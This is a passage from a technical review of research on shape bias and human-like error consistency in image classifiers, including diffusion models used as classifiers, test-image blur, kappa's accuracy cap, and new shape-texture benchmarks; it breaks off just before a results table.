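These scores are not quite comparable with those in other studies, because Lu and colleagues calculate shape bias separately for each of the 16 categories and report the median, but the differences within the table are very large. The fastest version doubled shape bias and slightly improved accuracy, so a network does not always have to lose accuracy to gain shape bias. The middle version also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers.

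The team then trained networks with only some of the three steps. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur alone, 44% for blur and colour together, and 85% for all three. Each figure comes from a single network, but the difference between contrast and blur is too large to be due to chance variation between training runs. Lu and colleagues argue that strong coarse components carry an object's overall structure, while weak ones carry little more than texture, and that only the contrast step separates the two. The contrast step probably also removes a lot of fine detail, which tends to have little power in natural photographs, so it may act partly as a second, stronger blur.

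The order of the images also matters. In a control experiment, a network saw the same range of degradations in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, its shape bias stayed below that of the network whose simulated vision improved from poor to good.

The middle version was also more robust. It was about twice as accurate as the standard network at the strongest levels of noise, blur and bad weather, and as objects became blurrier, its accuracy fell roughly as people's did. *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes a similar experiment with self-supervised networks that learned from videos of objects. The experiment imitated how infants' colour vision and visual sharpness develop, and added the smooth movement of scenes that infants see. These networks also became more robust.

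Lu and colleagues compare their networks with people on shape bias and blur but do not report error consistency. It is still unknown whether a network trained with an infant's visual history makes the same mistakes as adults.

### Whether more shape bias brings more human-like errors

If people recognise objects by shape, a network that does the same might be expected to stumble over the same images. *Beyond accuracy* supports this for the cue-conflict set:

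| Shape bias of the network | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | 0.066 |
| 21.4% | 0.068 |
| 34.7% | 0.098 |
| 81.4% | 0.195 |

The last network gets more than halfway to the kappa of 0.331 that Geirhos and colleagues found between two people. But the shape counts as the correct answer on these images, so a network that names the shape more often can reach a higher kappa. The maximum possible kappa rises from about 0.12 for the standard ResNet-50 to 0.44 for a network that names the shape on half of the images. Some of the increase in the table may therefore come from the network getting more images right, rather than from its errors matching people's more closely.

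In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs that they had rotated, blurred, recoloured, covered in noise, reduced to edges or partly blanked out. Hermann and colleagues had tested nearly the same alterations. Shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose in both models, but the ResNet's error consistency with people fell significantly, and the transformer's did not change significantly.

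Tuli and colleagues also compared *which* wrong answers people and models gave, something kappa doesn't measure. They counted how often each observer mistook each of the 16 categories for each of the other 15, which gives 240 kinds of error, and measured the distance between the human and model counts. Fine-tuning made the ResNet less human-like on this measure too. Before fine-tuning, the transformer had the higher kappa, but the ResNet's mix of errors was closer to the human one.

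Fine-tuning may have replaced many of the ResNet's texture answers and a few of its shape answers with categories that matched neither cue. This could explain the ResNet's result, because it would raise shape bias but tend to lower kappa. A drop in shape answers would be surprising, though, because similar image alterations increased their number in experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

Neither study is large enough to establish a general rule. The trend in *Beyond accuracy* comes from four networks and depends mostly on the one with 81.4% shape bias, while Tuli and colleagues' result comes from a single ResNet. In the 2021 survey, shape bias and error consistency rose together in adversarially trained networks. These three results suggest that the effect of shape bias on errors depends on how a network acquires that bias.

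In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained 39 ResNet-50 networks, each with a different alteration of the training images, and tested them on the 17 model-vs-human sets. They used only 100 ImageNet classes to save computation. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the five sets that change an image's style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and worse on the 12 that add noise and other distortions. Darkening the training images helped most overall. A wavy distortion left the network 3.5 points less accurate than one trained on unaltered images.

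The gain on style changes comes partly from how the test is scored. One of the five style sets consists of cue-conflict images, where the shape counts as the correct answer, so a network that relies on shape scores higher almost by definition. The loss on noise is not inevitable, since the stylised network of 2018 and the networks with infant-like training both had a high shape bias and handled noise better than standard networks. These mixed results support the conclusion of Golpayegani and colleagues that anyone who wants a robust model should work on robustness directly rather than through shape bias.

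### Text-to-image models as classifiers

The highest shape bias on record belongs to a model that nobody built to classify images. Imagen, from Google, generates a picture from a written description. It is a diffusion model, which means that it learned by taking images covered in random noise and predicting what they looked like without the noise, with the caption as a guide. Jaini and colleagues used this ability to get class decisions from it. To classify an image, they proceeded as follows:

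1. They added a random amount of noise to the image.
2. They asked the model to restore the noisy image 16 times, each time with a different category in the prompt "A bad photo of a …".
3. They measured how far each restored picture was from the original, by adding up the squared differences between their pixels.
4. They repeated this with new noise, averaged the distances for each category and chose the category with the smallest average.

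Take a picture with the shape of a dog and the texture of a clock. If the model expects a dog, it can restore the blotches in the noise to roughly the right places. If it expects a truck, it will tend to put wheels and windows where there were none, and the result will be further from the original. In symbols, the answer is the category k with the smallest average value of

w(t) × ‖x − r(x_t, k)‖²

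where x is the original image, x_t is the image with noise level t between 0 and 1, and r is the restored picture. The weight w(t) is exp(−7t), which is 1 with no noise and only 0.03 at the halfway point, so lightly noised images count most. The distance approximates how improbable the model finds the image given the prompt. If all categories are equally likely beforehand, the one that makes the image most probable is the best guess.

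Jaini and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion and Parti. Stable Diffusion is another diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the image. Parti builds an image piece by piece and can calculate an image's probability directly. The table lists the width to which they resized the images for each model.

| Model | Image width | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
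| Imagen | 64 pixels | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 512 pixels | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 256 pixels | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts | 224 pixels | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |

All three generators have a shape bias within the range of individual people, which runs from 92% to 99%. Imagen's 99% is higher than any result Lu and colleagues achieved two years later, although they describe theirs as the strongest reported. Imagen's accuracy is close to the human average of 0.72, and its error consistency was the highest of any model at the time. It did much worse than people on rotated images and on images without coarse detail. The method is far too slow for practical use because each decision requires many restored pictures.

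These results revived an old debate about human vision. In the 19th century, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the brain works out what in the world caused the image on the eye. This requires an internal model of how objects produce images, similar to the one an image generator has. Ordinary classifiers have no such model and go straight from pixels to a label. If learning to generate images makes a network's errors more like people's, the brain might be doing something similar.

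Jaini and colleagues also considered a simpler explanation, that a model trained to remove noise might learn to ignore texture because noise hides texture more than outlines. Across 60 models, those that did better on blurred images tended to have a higher shape bias, with a correlation of 0.59. To test for a causal effect, the team trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with the same kind of noise added.

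| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Trained with noise | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Trained and tested with noise | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Jaini and colleagues emphasise the 78% shape bias and conclude that diffusion-style training is a crucial factor. But adding noise to the *test* images accounted for 21 points of the 57-point rise in shape bias, and it lowered accuracy. Imagen is also tested on noisy images but is still accurate, so noise alone does not reproduce its results. Parti, which is not a diffusion model, has a shape bias of 92%.

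Training the same ResNet-50 on noisy images raised both its shape bias and how human-like its errors were, but testing it on noisy images then raised one measure and lowered the other.

### Blurring the test images

Imagen also differs from most classifiers in the size of its input images, which Jaini and colleagues mention only as a detail of their method. The version they used takes images 64 pixels wide, so they had to shrink the benchmark's 224-pixel images. An image 224 pixels wide can show up to 112 pairs of light and dark stripes side by side, while one 64 pixels wide can show only 32. Shrinking is therefore a low-pass filter that removes fine detail, including much of the texture, before the images reach the model.

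Wolff and colleagues suspected that this step, rather than the model's training, made Imagen's answers so human-like. They tested the idea on OpenCLIP ViT-H, a large open version of CLIP trained on two billion images. They altered only the test images, either shrinking them to 64 pixels and enlarging them again or blurring them. The people in the benchmark had seen the original, sharp images.

| Observer | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency |
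|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H, original images | 60% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H, shrunk to 64 pixels | 91% | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H, blurred | 96% | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| People (average) | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The best blur had a width of 2.5 pixels, which halves the contrast of stripes about 13 pixels apart and nearly erases much finer ones. With it, the model matched the human averages for shape bias and accuracy. Its error consistency with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37. In the earlier example of two observers with 200 errors each, this means the model and a person share 99 errors instead of 85, while two people share 109. The gain in consistency is more than twice the average difference the 2021 survey found between ImageNet networks and models trained on more data.

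Error consistency rose on all 17 sets, and blur or shrinking helped nearly every model tested. Models that cut the image into 14-pixel patches gained more than those with 32-pixel patches, perhaps because small patches lead a model to use fine detail. A ResNet-101 with slightly stronger blur reached a shape bias of 80% without retraining, two percentage points higher than the ResNet-50 that Jaini and colleagues had trained and tested with noise. Removing coarse detail instead of fine detail led to low accuracy and error consistency.

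Shape bias always increased with blur, but error consistency (kappa) rose to a peak and then declined. Part of the rise may have occurred because accuracy fell to the human level, which raises the maximum possible kappa.

Blurring the *training* images has had a much weaker effect on errors. Wolff and colleagues report that networks other researchers had trained on blurred photographs were only slightly more consistent with people than standard networks were, and their consistency stayed well below 0.2. A network trained on blurred images learns to cope with blur, so it may stop making the mistakes that people make when they can't see fine detail.

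### What people can see in 200 milliseconds

Wolff and colleagues think the blur works because it gives the model about as much detail as the human participants had. The eye's lens and the early stages of the visual system both weaken fine patterns. Vision scientists describe the overall effect with the contrast sensitivity function, which they measure by finding the faintest contrast at which people can still see stripes of different widths. With plenty of time, people are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When a pattern appears only briefly, they are most sensitive to wider stripes and see fine ones less well.

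The team used a standard model of contrast sensitivity, based on measurements published in 1979, to calculate a sensitivity curve for the benchmark's 200-millisecond flash and image size. They then looked for the blur that best matched this curve, giving more weight to coarse patterns because natural images contain more of them. The best match had a width of about 2.5 pixels, the same as the blur that produced the highest error consistency.

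They also used the calculated human curve as the filter, which gave an error consistency of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from the best blur. This is probably the strongest evidence for their explanation. The team had picked the 2.5-pixel blur for its high benchmark score, but the curve came from decades-old experiments with stripes and was calculated without the benchmark's answers.

If the explanation is right, people who look for longer should agree best with a model that receives sharper images. Wolff and colleagues did not test this, because with longer viewing more errors are slips and people start moving their eyes. Until someone can test it, it remains possible that the blur reflects 200-millisecond viewing more than human vision in general.

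The team also tested whether another filter would work better than blur. They optimised the strength of each spatial frequency in the images so that the unchanged ViT-H would be right and wrong on the same images as people. The resulting filter kept mainly low frequencies, much like a blur, and gave an error consistency of 0.38. That score is hard to trust on its own because the filter had 12,544 adjustable numbers and the team fitted and tested it on the same set of fewer than 12,000 images. They smoothed the filter and penalised complexity to limit overfitting, but some of the score could still come from quirks of these images. The filter's general form is more informative because the procedure did not force it to keep mainly low frequencies.

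### What remains of the case for generative training

Results with blurred and shrunken images remove the main reason for attributing Imagen's human-like errors to its having learned to generate images. An ordinary CLIP-style model given images with the same loss of detail makes more human-like errors, scoring 0.35 against Imagen's 0.31. The other two generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, never had unusually human-like errors. They scored 0.26 and 0.23, below the 0.28 of the ViT-H with sharp images.

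Stable Diffusion and Parti had a shape bias above 90% even though their input images, 512 and 256 pixels wide respectively, lost no detail from shrinking. Wolff and colleagues concentrate on Imagen and do not explain this result. Both models compress the image into a shorter code before processing it, which may discard some texture. The prompt may also contribute, since Jaini and colleagues used the same "bad photo" wording that had given CLIP an unusually high shape bias in their tests.

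Generative training could still be part of the reason. To find out, someone would have to train a generator and a classifier on the same images, at the same resolution, and test both with the same prompts. The models that Jaini and colleagues compared differ in all these respects.

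## How reliable the error consistency figures are

Blurring the test images raised a CLIP-style model's error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average. The two changes may be connected, because kappa, the measure of error consistency, depends partly on how close two observers are in accuracy. Kappa is also noisy, and on a small test a single image can shift it noticeably. Both problems make it harder to tell how much of the consistency gap is real and which differences between models are meaningful.

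### Why unequal accuracy limits kappa

Two observers who make different numbers of errors can't agree on every image. Suppose a person gets 720 of 1,000 images right and a model gets 800 right. The person makes 280 errors and the model 200. They agree most when all 200 of the model's errors are among the person's 280, but that still leaves 80 images that only the person gets wrong. The highest possible agreement is 1 minus the difference in accuracy, which is 0.92 here. Chance alone would produce an agreement of 0.72 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.20 = 0.632, so

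highest kappa = (0.92 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632) = 0.78

If the model is 95% correct, it makes only 50 errors, and the two must disagree on at least 230 images. The highest agreement is then 0.77, the expected agreement is 0.698, and the cap on kappa falls to 0.24. With p for the lower accuracy and q for the higher, the general formula is

highest kappa = 2p(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq)

The table applies it to a person who is 72% correct.

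| Model accuracy | Model errors per 1,000 images | Highest agreement | Highest kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 280 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 200 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 95% | 50 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

Pairs of people have an average error consistency (kappa) of 0.43 on the benchmark. Above roughly 90% accuracy, a model can't reach that figure with a person of average accuracy, even if it fails only on images that the person also gets wrong. A model that keeps improving must therefore end up with a low kappa. Klein and colleagues prove that, in the extreme case, an observer who makes no errors has a kappa of 0 with anyone who makes some.

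The maximum possible kappa depends on the two accuracies themselves as well as on the difference between them. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) derives this maximum for the most favourable case, where one accuracy is as far above 50% as the other is below it. If the accuracies differ by d, expressed as a fraction, the maximum is (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). A difference of 23 points therefore allows a kappa of up to 0.56 in that case, but only 0.24 when the accuracies are 72% and 95%.

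Average accuracies can hide how much accuracy differences limit kappa, because the benchmark computes kappa separately for each level of each alteration. If a person is 90% correct on lightly altered images and 50% correct on heavily altered ones, and a model is 70% correct on both, their averages are equal, but kappa can't exceed 0.41 on the lightly altered images or 0.60 on the heavily altered ones. A cap calculated from overall averages, such as the 0.7 for Noisy Student, is therefore probably too high.

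Klein and colleagues found many levels at which people and models differed so much in accuracy that kappa could only be very small. Two people usually differ less in accuracy, so kappa is higher between people than between people and models partly because of the measure itself. Dropping the mismatched levels would make the models' scores incomparable, since each model would need a different selection.

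### Kappa as a rate of copying

Klein and colleagues' copying model helps to explain the cap. In this model, one observer copies the other's results on a fraction c of the images and otherwise responds independently. If both have the same accuracy and would agree by chance on a fraction E of the images, their observed agreement is c + (1 − c)E. Subtracting E gives c(1 − E), and dividing that by 1 − E gives kappa. At equal accuracy, kappa therefore equals c, the probability of copying.

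At unequal accuracy, a mismatch factor enters:

kappa = c × 2p(1 − p) / (p + q − 2pq)

Here p is the accuracy of the person being copied and q is the model's accuracy. For a person at 72%, the factor is 1.10 with a model at 80% and 1.34 with a model at 95%. At a kappa of 0.20, the 80% model would have copied the person on 18% of the images and the 95% model on 15%.

A model that copies this person is wrong on 28% of the copied images. To be 95% correct overall, it can copy the person on at most 18% of the images, even if it gets all the others right. Multiplying 0.18 by the factor of 1.34 gives 0.24, the cap in the table.

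When a person is right on exactly half of the images, the factor is 1 for every model, which makes kappa easier to interpret and models easier to compare. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images that people get right about half the time. Kappa is still capped with such images, since a model that is 95% correct could copy such a person on at most 10% of them. On practical grounds, however, Klein and colleagues also advise aiming for an accuracy of around 75%, because participants lose motivation when a task is too hard.

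### How much of the gap the cap explains

On some images, the cap that unequal accuracy puts on kappa explains nearly all of the low score. Qian and colleagues re-examined the answers to the edge drawings, where people were far more accurate than the networks, and found that kappa was low wherever the difference in accuracy was large. They argue that this partly accounts for the low agreement between people and models. It may also explain why models trained on more data seem more human-like, since their accuracy on unusual images is closer to people's.

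The silhouette test in *More Accurate, Less Human* shows that the cap on kappa can't explain below-human scores for models that were between 72% and 85% correct. People were right on 72% of the 80 silhouettes. Three models were right on 76%, which allows a kappa of up to about 0.89, but their scores were 0.22 for a vision transformer trained on labelled images, 0.47 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.51 for GPT-5.5. Two people compared with each other averaged 0.49. The most accurate model, GPT-5.4 Pro, also scored 0.49. It was right on 85% of the images it answered, but gave no usable answer for six.

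*More Accurate, Less Human* goes further and argues, too strongly, that accuracy leaves kappa free to vary because kappa is a rescaled covariance, which measures how closely a model's successes follow the share of people who get each image right. But when every answer is either right or wrong, the two accuracies also limit the covariance, which puts the same cap on kappa.

Qian and colleagues also looked for the gap with a measure that does not depend on accuracy in this way. For each pair of classes, such as cars and chairs, they found the combination of internal responses that best separated the two, which gave each image a position on a scale from one class to the other. They then correlated the positions for two observers to see whether both placed the same images near the borderline.

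Brain recordings from two monkeys that viewed 3,200 images had a correlation of 0.57 with each other. The average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29 for 43 networks trained on ImageNet and 0.24 for 13 models trained on more data, including CLIP and Noisy Student. The gap therefore appears without the cap, and larger training sets did not narrow it. This evidence is indirect because it comes from about 100 neurons in each monkey and concerns internal responses rather than choices.

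The readout can distort kappa too. Qian and colleagues found that averaging probabilities, the usual way to convert ImageNet classes to the 16 categories, made networks choose a few categories far too often on edge drawings. Networks that overuse the same categories tend to fail on the same images, which inflates their agreement with each other. Fitting a new linear readout raised their accuracy and lowered that agreement. Geirhos and colleagues used the averaging method when they found that networks agree with one another more than people do, so this result casts doubt on their finding.

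### How noisy kappa is

A kappa can depend on only a few images. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) reports a mental rotation test, in which people judge whether two shapes seen from different angles are the same. Two groups of people were right on 96.2% and 94.7% of 550 trials, and their error consistency (kappa) was 0.163. These figures correspond to 21 and 29 errors, five of them shared. With six shared errors, kappa would have been 0.20, and with four, 0.12. A model with 21 errors had a kappa of 0.01 with the first group and 0.08 with the second, which corresponds to one and three shared errors. The paper's conclusion that the model does not capture human errors is based on these few trials.

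Klein and colleagues measured the uncertainty in kappa by bootstrapping. They drew images at random from the existing test, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, then recalculated kappa. They repeated this many times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

They also used the copying model to simulate pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5. With 400 trials, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models. It was wider when the observers were nearly always right or wrong. With few trials, the kappa for such observers also tended to be too low, because it is counted as 0 when one of them happens to make no errors in the sample.

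Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy no higher than 90%, but many levels of the model-vs-human benchmark have only 160 images. The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so 1,000 trials would give a width of about 0.13 in their example. Averaging over people, levels and 17 sets makes the final scores much steadier, but the score for a single alteration can still be very uncertain.

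### Which comparisons hold up

Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the whole benchmark calculation for the 52 models in the 2021 survey. They still found that people agree with one another more than models agree with people. But the exact order of the models was not reliable, because every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

The broad order of the models was more stable. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with the rankings from 10,000 bootstrap samples using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation equal to the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau averaged 0.88, which means that on average 94% of pairs kept their order and 6% swapped. (The paper gives 88% as the share that kept their order, which does not fit its own definition of tau.) The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 pairs swapped in a typical sample.

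Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their similarity to primate brains and behaviour, uses the same human data. A vision transformer trained with CLIP's method came first for error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second. The intervals behind this comparison are estimates, because Brain-Score does not store each model's individual answers. Klein and colleagues simulated the answers with the copying model and had to guess each model's accuracy.

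Some neighbouring models may differ reliably in how human-like they are even though their intervals overlap. *More Accurate, Less Human* points out that all the models classify the same images, so a bootstrap of the *difference* between two models can be more precise than their separate intervals suggest. The pairs that differ reliably can't be identified from the published scores alone. The bootstrap also redraws images rather than people, so it doesn't measure how the scores would change with different participants. That could matter a great deal, because most of the 17 sets have only four people.

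Many comparisons about scale depend on differences too small to show whether more data helps or harms. In the 2021 survey, for example, training on more images raised the error consistency of the SWSL ResNet-50 by 0.003 and lowered that of a large vision transformer by 0.016. Average error consistency was 0.19 for ImageNet-only models and 0.23 for the others. This difference is somewhat more reliable because it combines many models, but all of them were scored against the same few people's answers.

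The ranking of models also changes with the difficulty of the images. Xu and colleagues measured agreement by combining error consistency with how often two observers gave the same wrong answer. They then divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same images. Convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did on mild distortions, but less on strong ones. Models trained on both images and text did well on mild and strong distortions, though none came close to the human level. An overall ranking therefore depends partly on how many mild and strong distortions the benchmark includes.

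The silhouette results need similar caution. Four models reached the human level of 0.489, while 30 other models that were more accurate than people did not. Dividing the models this way treats each score as exact. Gemini 3 Flash, at 0.482, counts as falling short, although a difference that small is not meaningful with 80 images.

### The best attainable scores

Since high accuracy limits kappa, no model can have both perfect accuracy and perfect error consistency. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best combinations that the benchmark allows, using each participant's recorded answers. They wrote kappa as

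kappa = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

where p is the model's accuracy, q is one person's accuracy and r is the share of images that both get right. Once the number of correct answers is fixed, only r can change, and each image adds to it separately. The best strategy is then to get the images right that would raise the average kappa most, which are broadly the ones that most people got right. Wolff and colleagues repeated this for every possible number of correct answers at each level, then combined the levels.

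The highest possible error consistency is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy rises towards 100%, the highest possible value falls smoothly towards zero.

A model could agree with people more than they agree with each other, which is at a kappa of 0.43, because everyone makes some errors that nobody else makes. Suppose three people see 100 images. All three fail on the same ten, and each also fails on ten that the others get right. Any two of them have a kappa of 0.375. A model that fails only on the ten shared images has a kappa of 0.615 with each person, because it has no errors of its own to lower the agreement.

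A model can therefore score above the human average. On silhouettes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.589, while individual people scored between 0.313 and 0.616 when *More Accurate, Less Human* compared each with the other nine. But 0.674 is not a realistic target, because Wolff and colleagues fitted the ideal answers to particular people's recorded results, including slips that a model could not predict from the images.

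Wolff and colleagues argue that the frontier reflects a deeper trade-off, because a model with superhuman accuracy must use features that people do not. The mathematics alone doesn't establish this. A person with more time to look would probably also make fewer errors, and so agree less with people who saw the images for 200 milliseconds. A low kappa at very high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses non-human cues. The trade-off also isn't what limits current models. The blurred model has human-level accuracy, but its kappa of 0.37 is well below the frontier.

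### How much of the blur's effect comes from matching human accuracy

As Wolff and colleagues blurred the images more strongly, the OpenCLIP models tended to reach their highest error consistency when their accuracy matched people's. This would be expected if matching accuracy partly explained the higher consistency. For the ViT-H, the cap on error consistency calculated from average accuracies rises from 0.84 to 1.

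Correcting for accuracy can shrink or enlarge the gain in error consistency, depending on the method. As a share of its cap, the vision model's kappa rises only from 0.33 to 0.37, less than half the original gain. In the copying model, the fraction copied rises from 26% to 37%, slightly more than the original gain.

Counting errors is more informative. If the benchmark were a single set of 1,000 images, the model would make 220 errors on the sharp images and share about 114 of them with a person who makes 280. On the blurred images it would make 280 errors and share about 153. The 60 extra errors add about 39 shared ones. If they had fallen at random on images the model got right when sharp, only about 13 would be shared, and kappa would drop to 0.24. Lower accuracy raised the maximum possible agreement, but agreement rose because the extra errors fell disproportionately on images the person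 also got wrong.

Near-human average accuracy is not enough for high error consistency in other models either. CLIP with 80 prompts, Imagen and the larger SWSL model each classify 70% or 71% of the images correctly, but their kappas range only from 0.24 to 0.31. Their average accuracies could still hide large mismatches with humans at individual levels, and blurring might reduce those mismatches.

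It is also possible that anything that makes the task harder would add errors on the same images, such as those where the object is small or partly hidden. Wolff and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed coarse detail instead of fine detail, but accuracy fell so sharply that the mismatch in accuracy could explain the low error consistency.

A better control would make the images harder to recognize while keeping their fine detail, for example by covering parts of them. Researchers would adjust how strongly the images were altered until the same model was as accurate on them as on the blurred images, at every level of every set. If kappa still rose to about 0.37, most of the blur's effect would come from making the task harder. If it stayed near 0.28 or fell, the loss of fine detail would be the better explanation.

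## Whether a high shape score means human-like shape perception

Researchers often take a high shape bias as evidence for three claims. The weakest is that a model prefers shape when shape and texture indicate different classes. A stronger claim is that it depends on shape when it classifies ordinary photographs, in which the two cues agree. The strongest is that it represents shape as people do, including how an object's parts fit together. A cue-conflict test directly supports only the weakest claim, and even that support depends on the quality of the images.

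### Whether people can recognise both cues

A fair test of whether an observer prefers shape or texture needs images in which the observer could recognise both. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. They named 78% of the shapes correctly but only 42% of the textures.

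People also disagreed more about the textures than about the shapes. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as error consistency but compares the categories people chose, not just whether they were right. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

People's shape bias of 96% may therefore arise partly because they could not recognise some textures. Suppose a person recognises 78% of the shapes and, independently, 42% of the textures, and chooses at random when they recognise both. They would have a shape bias of about 71% without preferring shape. The actual 96% is far higher, so people do prefer shape, but probably less strongly than the score suggests.

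Part of the problem is that style transfer does not control how strong each cue is. In one image, elephant skin obscures the shape of a keyboard, and in another, a clock texture hides a bear. Style transfer also doesn't fully separate texture from shape. Kim and colleagues found that the classes models recognised well by texture in cue-conflict images were, to some extent, the same classes they recognised well from pure shapes, which suggests that the textures contain pieces of shape. For man-made objects, the original texture images showed many copies of the object, so some of its contours were bound to remain.

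*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives a network more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. Participants in the original experiment answered by clicking on small silhouettes of the categories, which may have led them to favour shape when they were unsure.

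### Showing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues built a test, REFINED-BIAS, that shows shape and texture in separate images. It has 6,000 images from 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses, and ten with a distinctive surface, such as strawberries. To make a shape image, software finds the object in a photograph, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make a texture image, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them so that no outline remains.

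A separate group of 66 people identified shapes with 99% accuracy and textures with 87%. Agreement between people (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.98 for shapes and 0.79 for textures, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the cue-conflict images. Some of this improvement must come from the choice of classes, since the team picked ones that people can easily recognise from a single cue.

Models have to rank all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of choosing among a few categories. Each image then counts according to the position of the correct class in the ranking:

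cue score = average of (1 / rank of the correct class)

Kim and colleagues calculate a shape score and a texture score from where the correct class falls in the model's ranking. An image contributes 1 if the correct class comes first, 0.5 if it comes second and 0.01 if it comes hundredth. They define shape preference as the shape score divided by the sum of the two scores.

The new scores reverse some familiar comparisons. All the networks in the table are versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs or altered copies of them.

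| Training | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape score | Texture score | New shape preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% |
| Stylised and ordinary images, then fine-tuned on ImageNet | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 | 56% |
| Blended and partly erased images, long training | 20% | 0.85 | 0.68 | 56% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% |

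The adversarially trained network has by far the highest shape bias but the lowest shape score, so on these drawings, at least, it is worse at recognising shape than the standard network. The network trained on blended images has a slightly lower shape bias than the standard one but recognises both cues much better.

The third row is also relevant to Shape-ResNet, the 2018 network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stylised images and then fine-tuned. Its shape bias is almost the same as a standard network's, but its shape score is clearly higher. Stylised training may therefore have improved its use of shape in a way that the cue-conflict test does not detect.

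One weakness of REFINED-BIAS is that its cues never conflict, so a network could recognise both perfectly, score 50%, and still follow texture whenever shape and texture conflicted in other images. The test measures which cues a network can recognise rather than which it prefers. Kim and colleagues argue that it is still a better-founded measure of preference, because failure to recognise one of two competing cues can't distort the score.

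The evidence offered for the new measure is that it gives the expected results. Four kinds of training that should favour shape significantly raised shape preference, while adversarial training had no significant effect. But in a repeat of the test with classes that lack a distinctive shape or surface, only adversarial training had a significant effect. The conclusions therefore depend heavily on the choice of classes.

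In models trained on much more data, REFINED-BIAS shows a clearer preference for shape than the cue-conflict test does. Kim and colleagues fitted new output layers to three OpenCLIP models, trained on two billion images, and three DINOv2 models, which learned from 142 million images without labels. On cue-conflict images, only one of the three OpenCLIP models differed significantly from an even split between shape and texture. On REFINED-BIAS, all three preferred shape (p = 0.002 or less). The DINOv2 models showed a significant preference on both tests. These results establish the direction of the preference but not its size. Within each family, the models that were more accurate on ImageNet recognised both cues better, so they had not simply learned to ignore texture.

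### How shape bias can rise without better shape recognition

The adversarially trained network is an extreme case of a more general pattern. In *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* (2024), Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez examined more than 100 trained models and found that higher shape bias came at least as much from weaker use of texture as from better use of shape. They proposed a corrected score:

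corrected shape bias = √(shape bias × share of all images classified by shape)

An AlexNet with random parameters shows why shape bias needs to be corrected. It named the shape on 5.75% of the images, about the rate expected from guessing among 16 categories. Guesses match the shape and the texture about equally often, so its shape bias was 47%, more than twice that of a trained ResNet-50, but its corrected score was only 0.16.

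None of the trained models named the shape on more than 52.5% of the images. The vision-language model InternVL-Chat later reached 61%, compared with 78% for people.

Even the corrected score depends on the background. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested 86 models on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background but not from the object. Scores rose substantially across the models, although the shapes had not changed. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the one from training on stylised images.

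### Removing one cue at a time

A network's preference when shape and texture conflict doesn't show how much it depends on either cue in ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues measured this dependence by weakening one cue at a time and recording how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly those that a standard ResNet-50 had classified most confidently.

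The researchers disrupted an object's overall shape by cutting the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as the contour of an ear. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds and chose from written category names instead of silhouettes.

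The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each observer kept.

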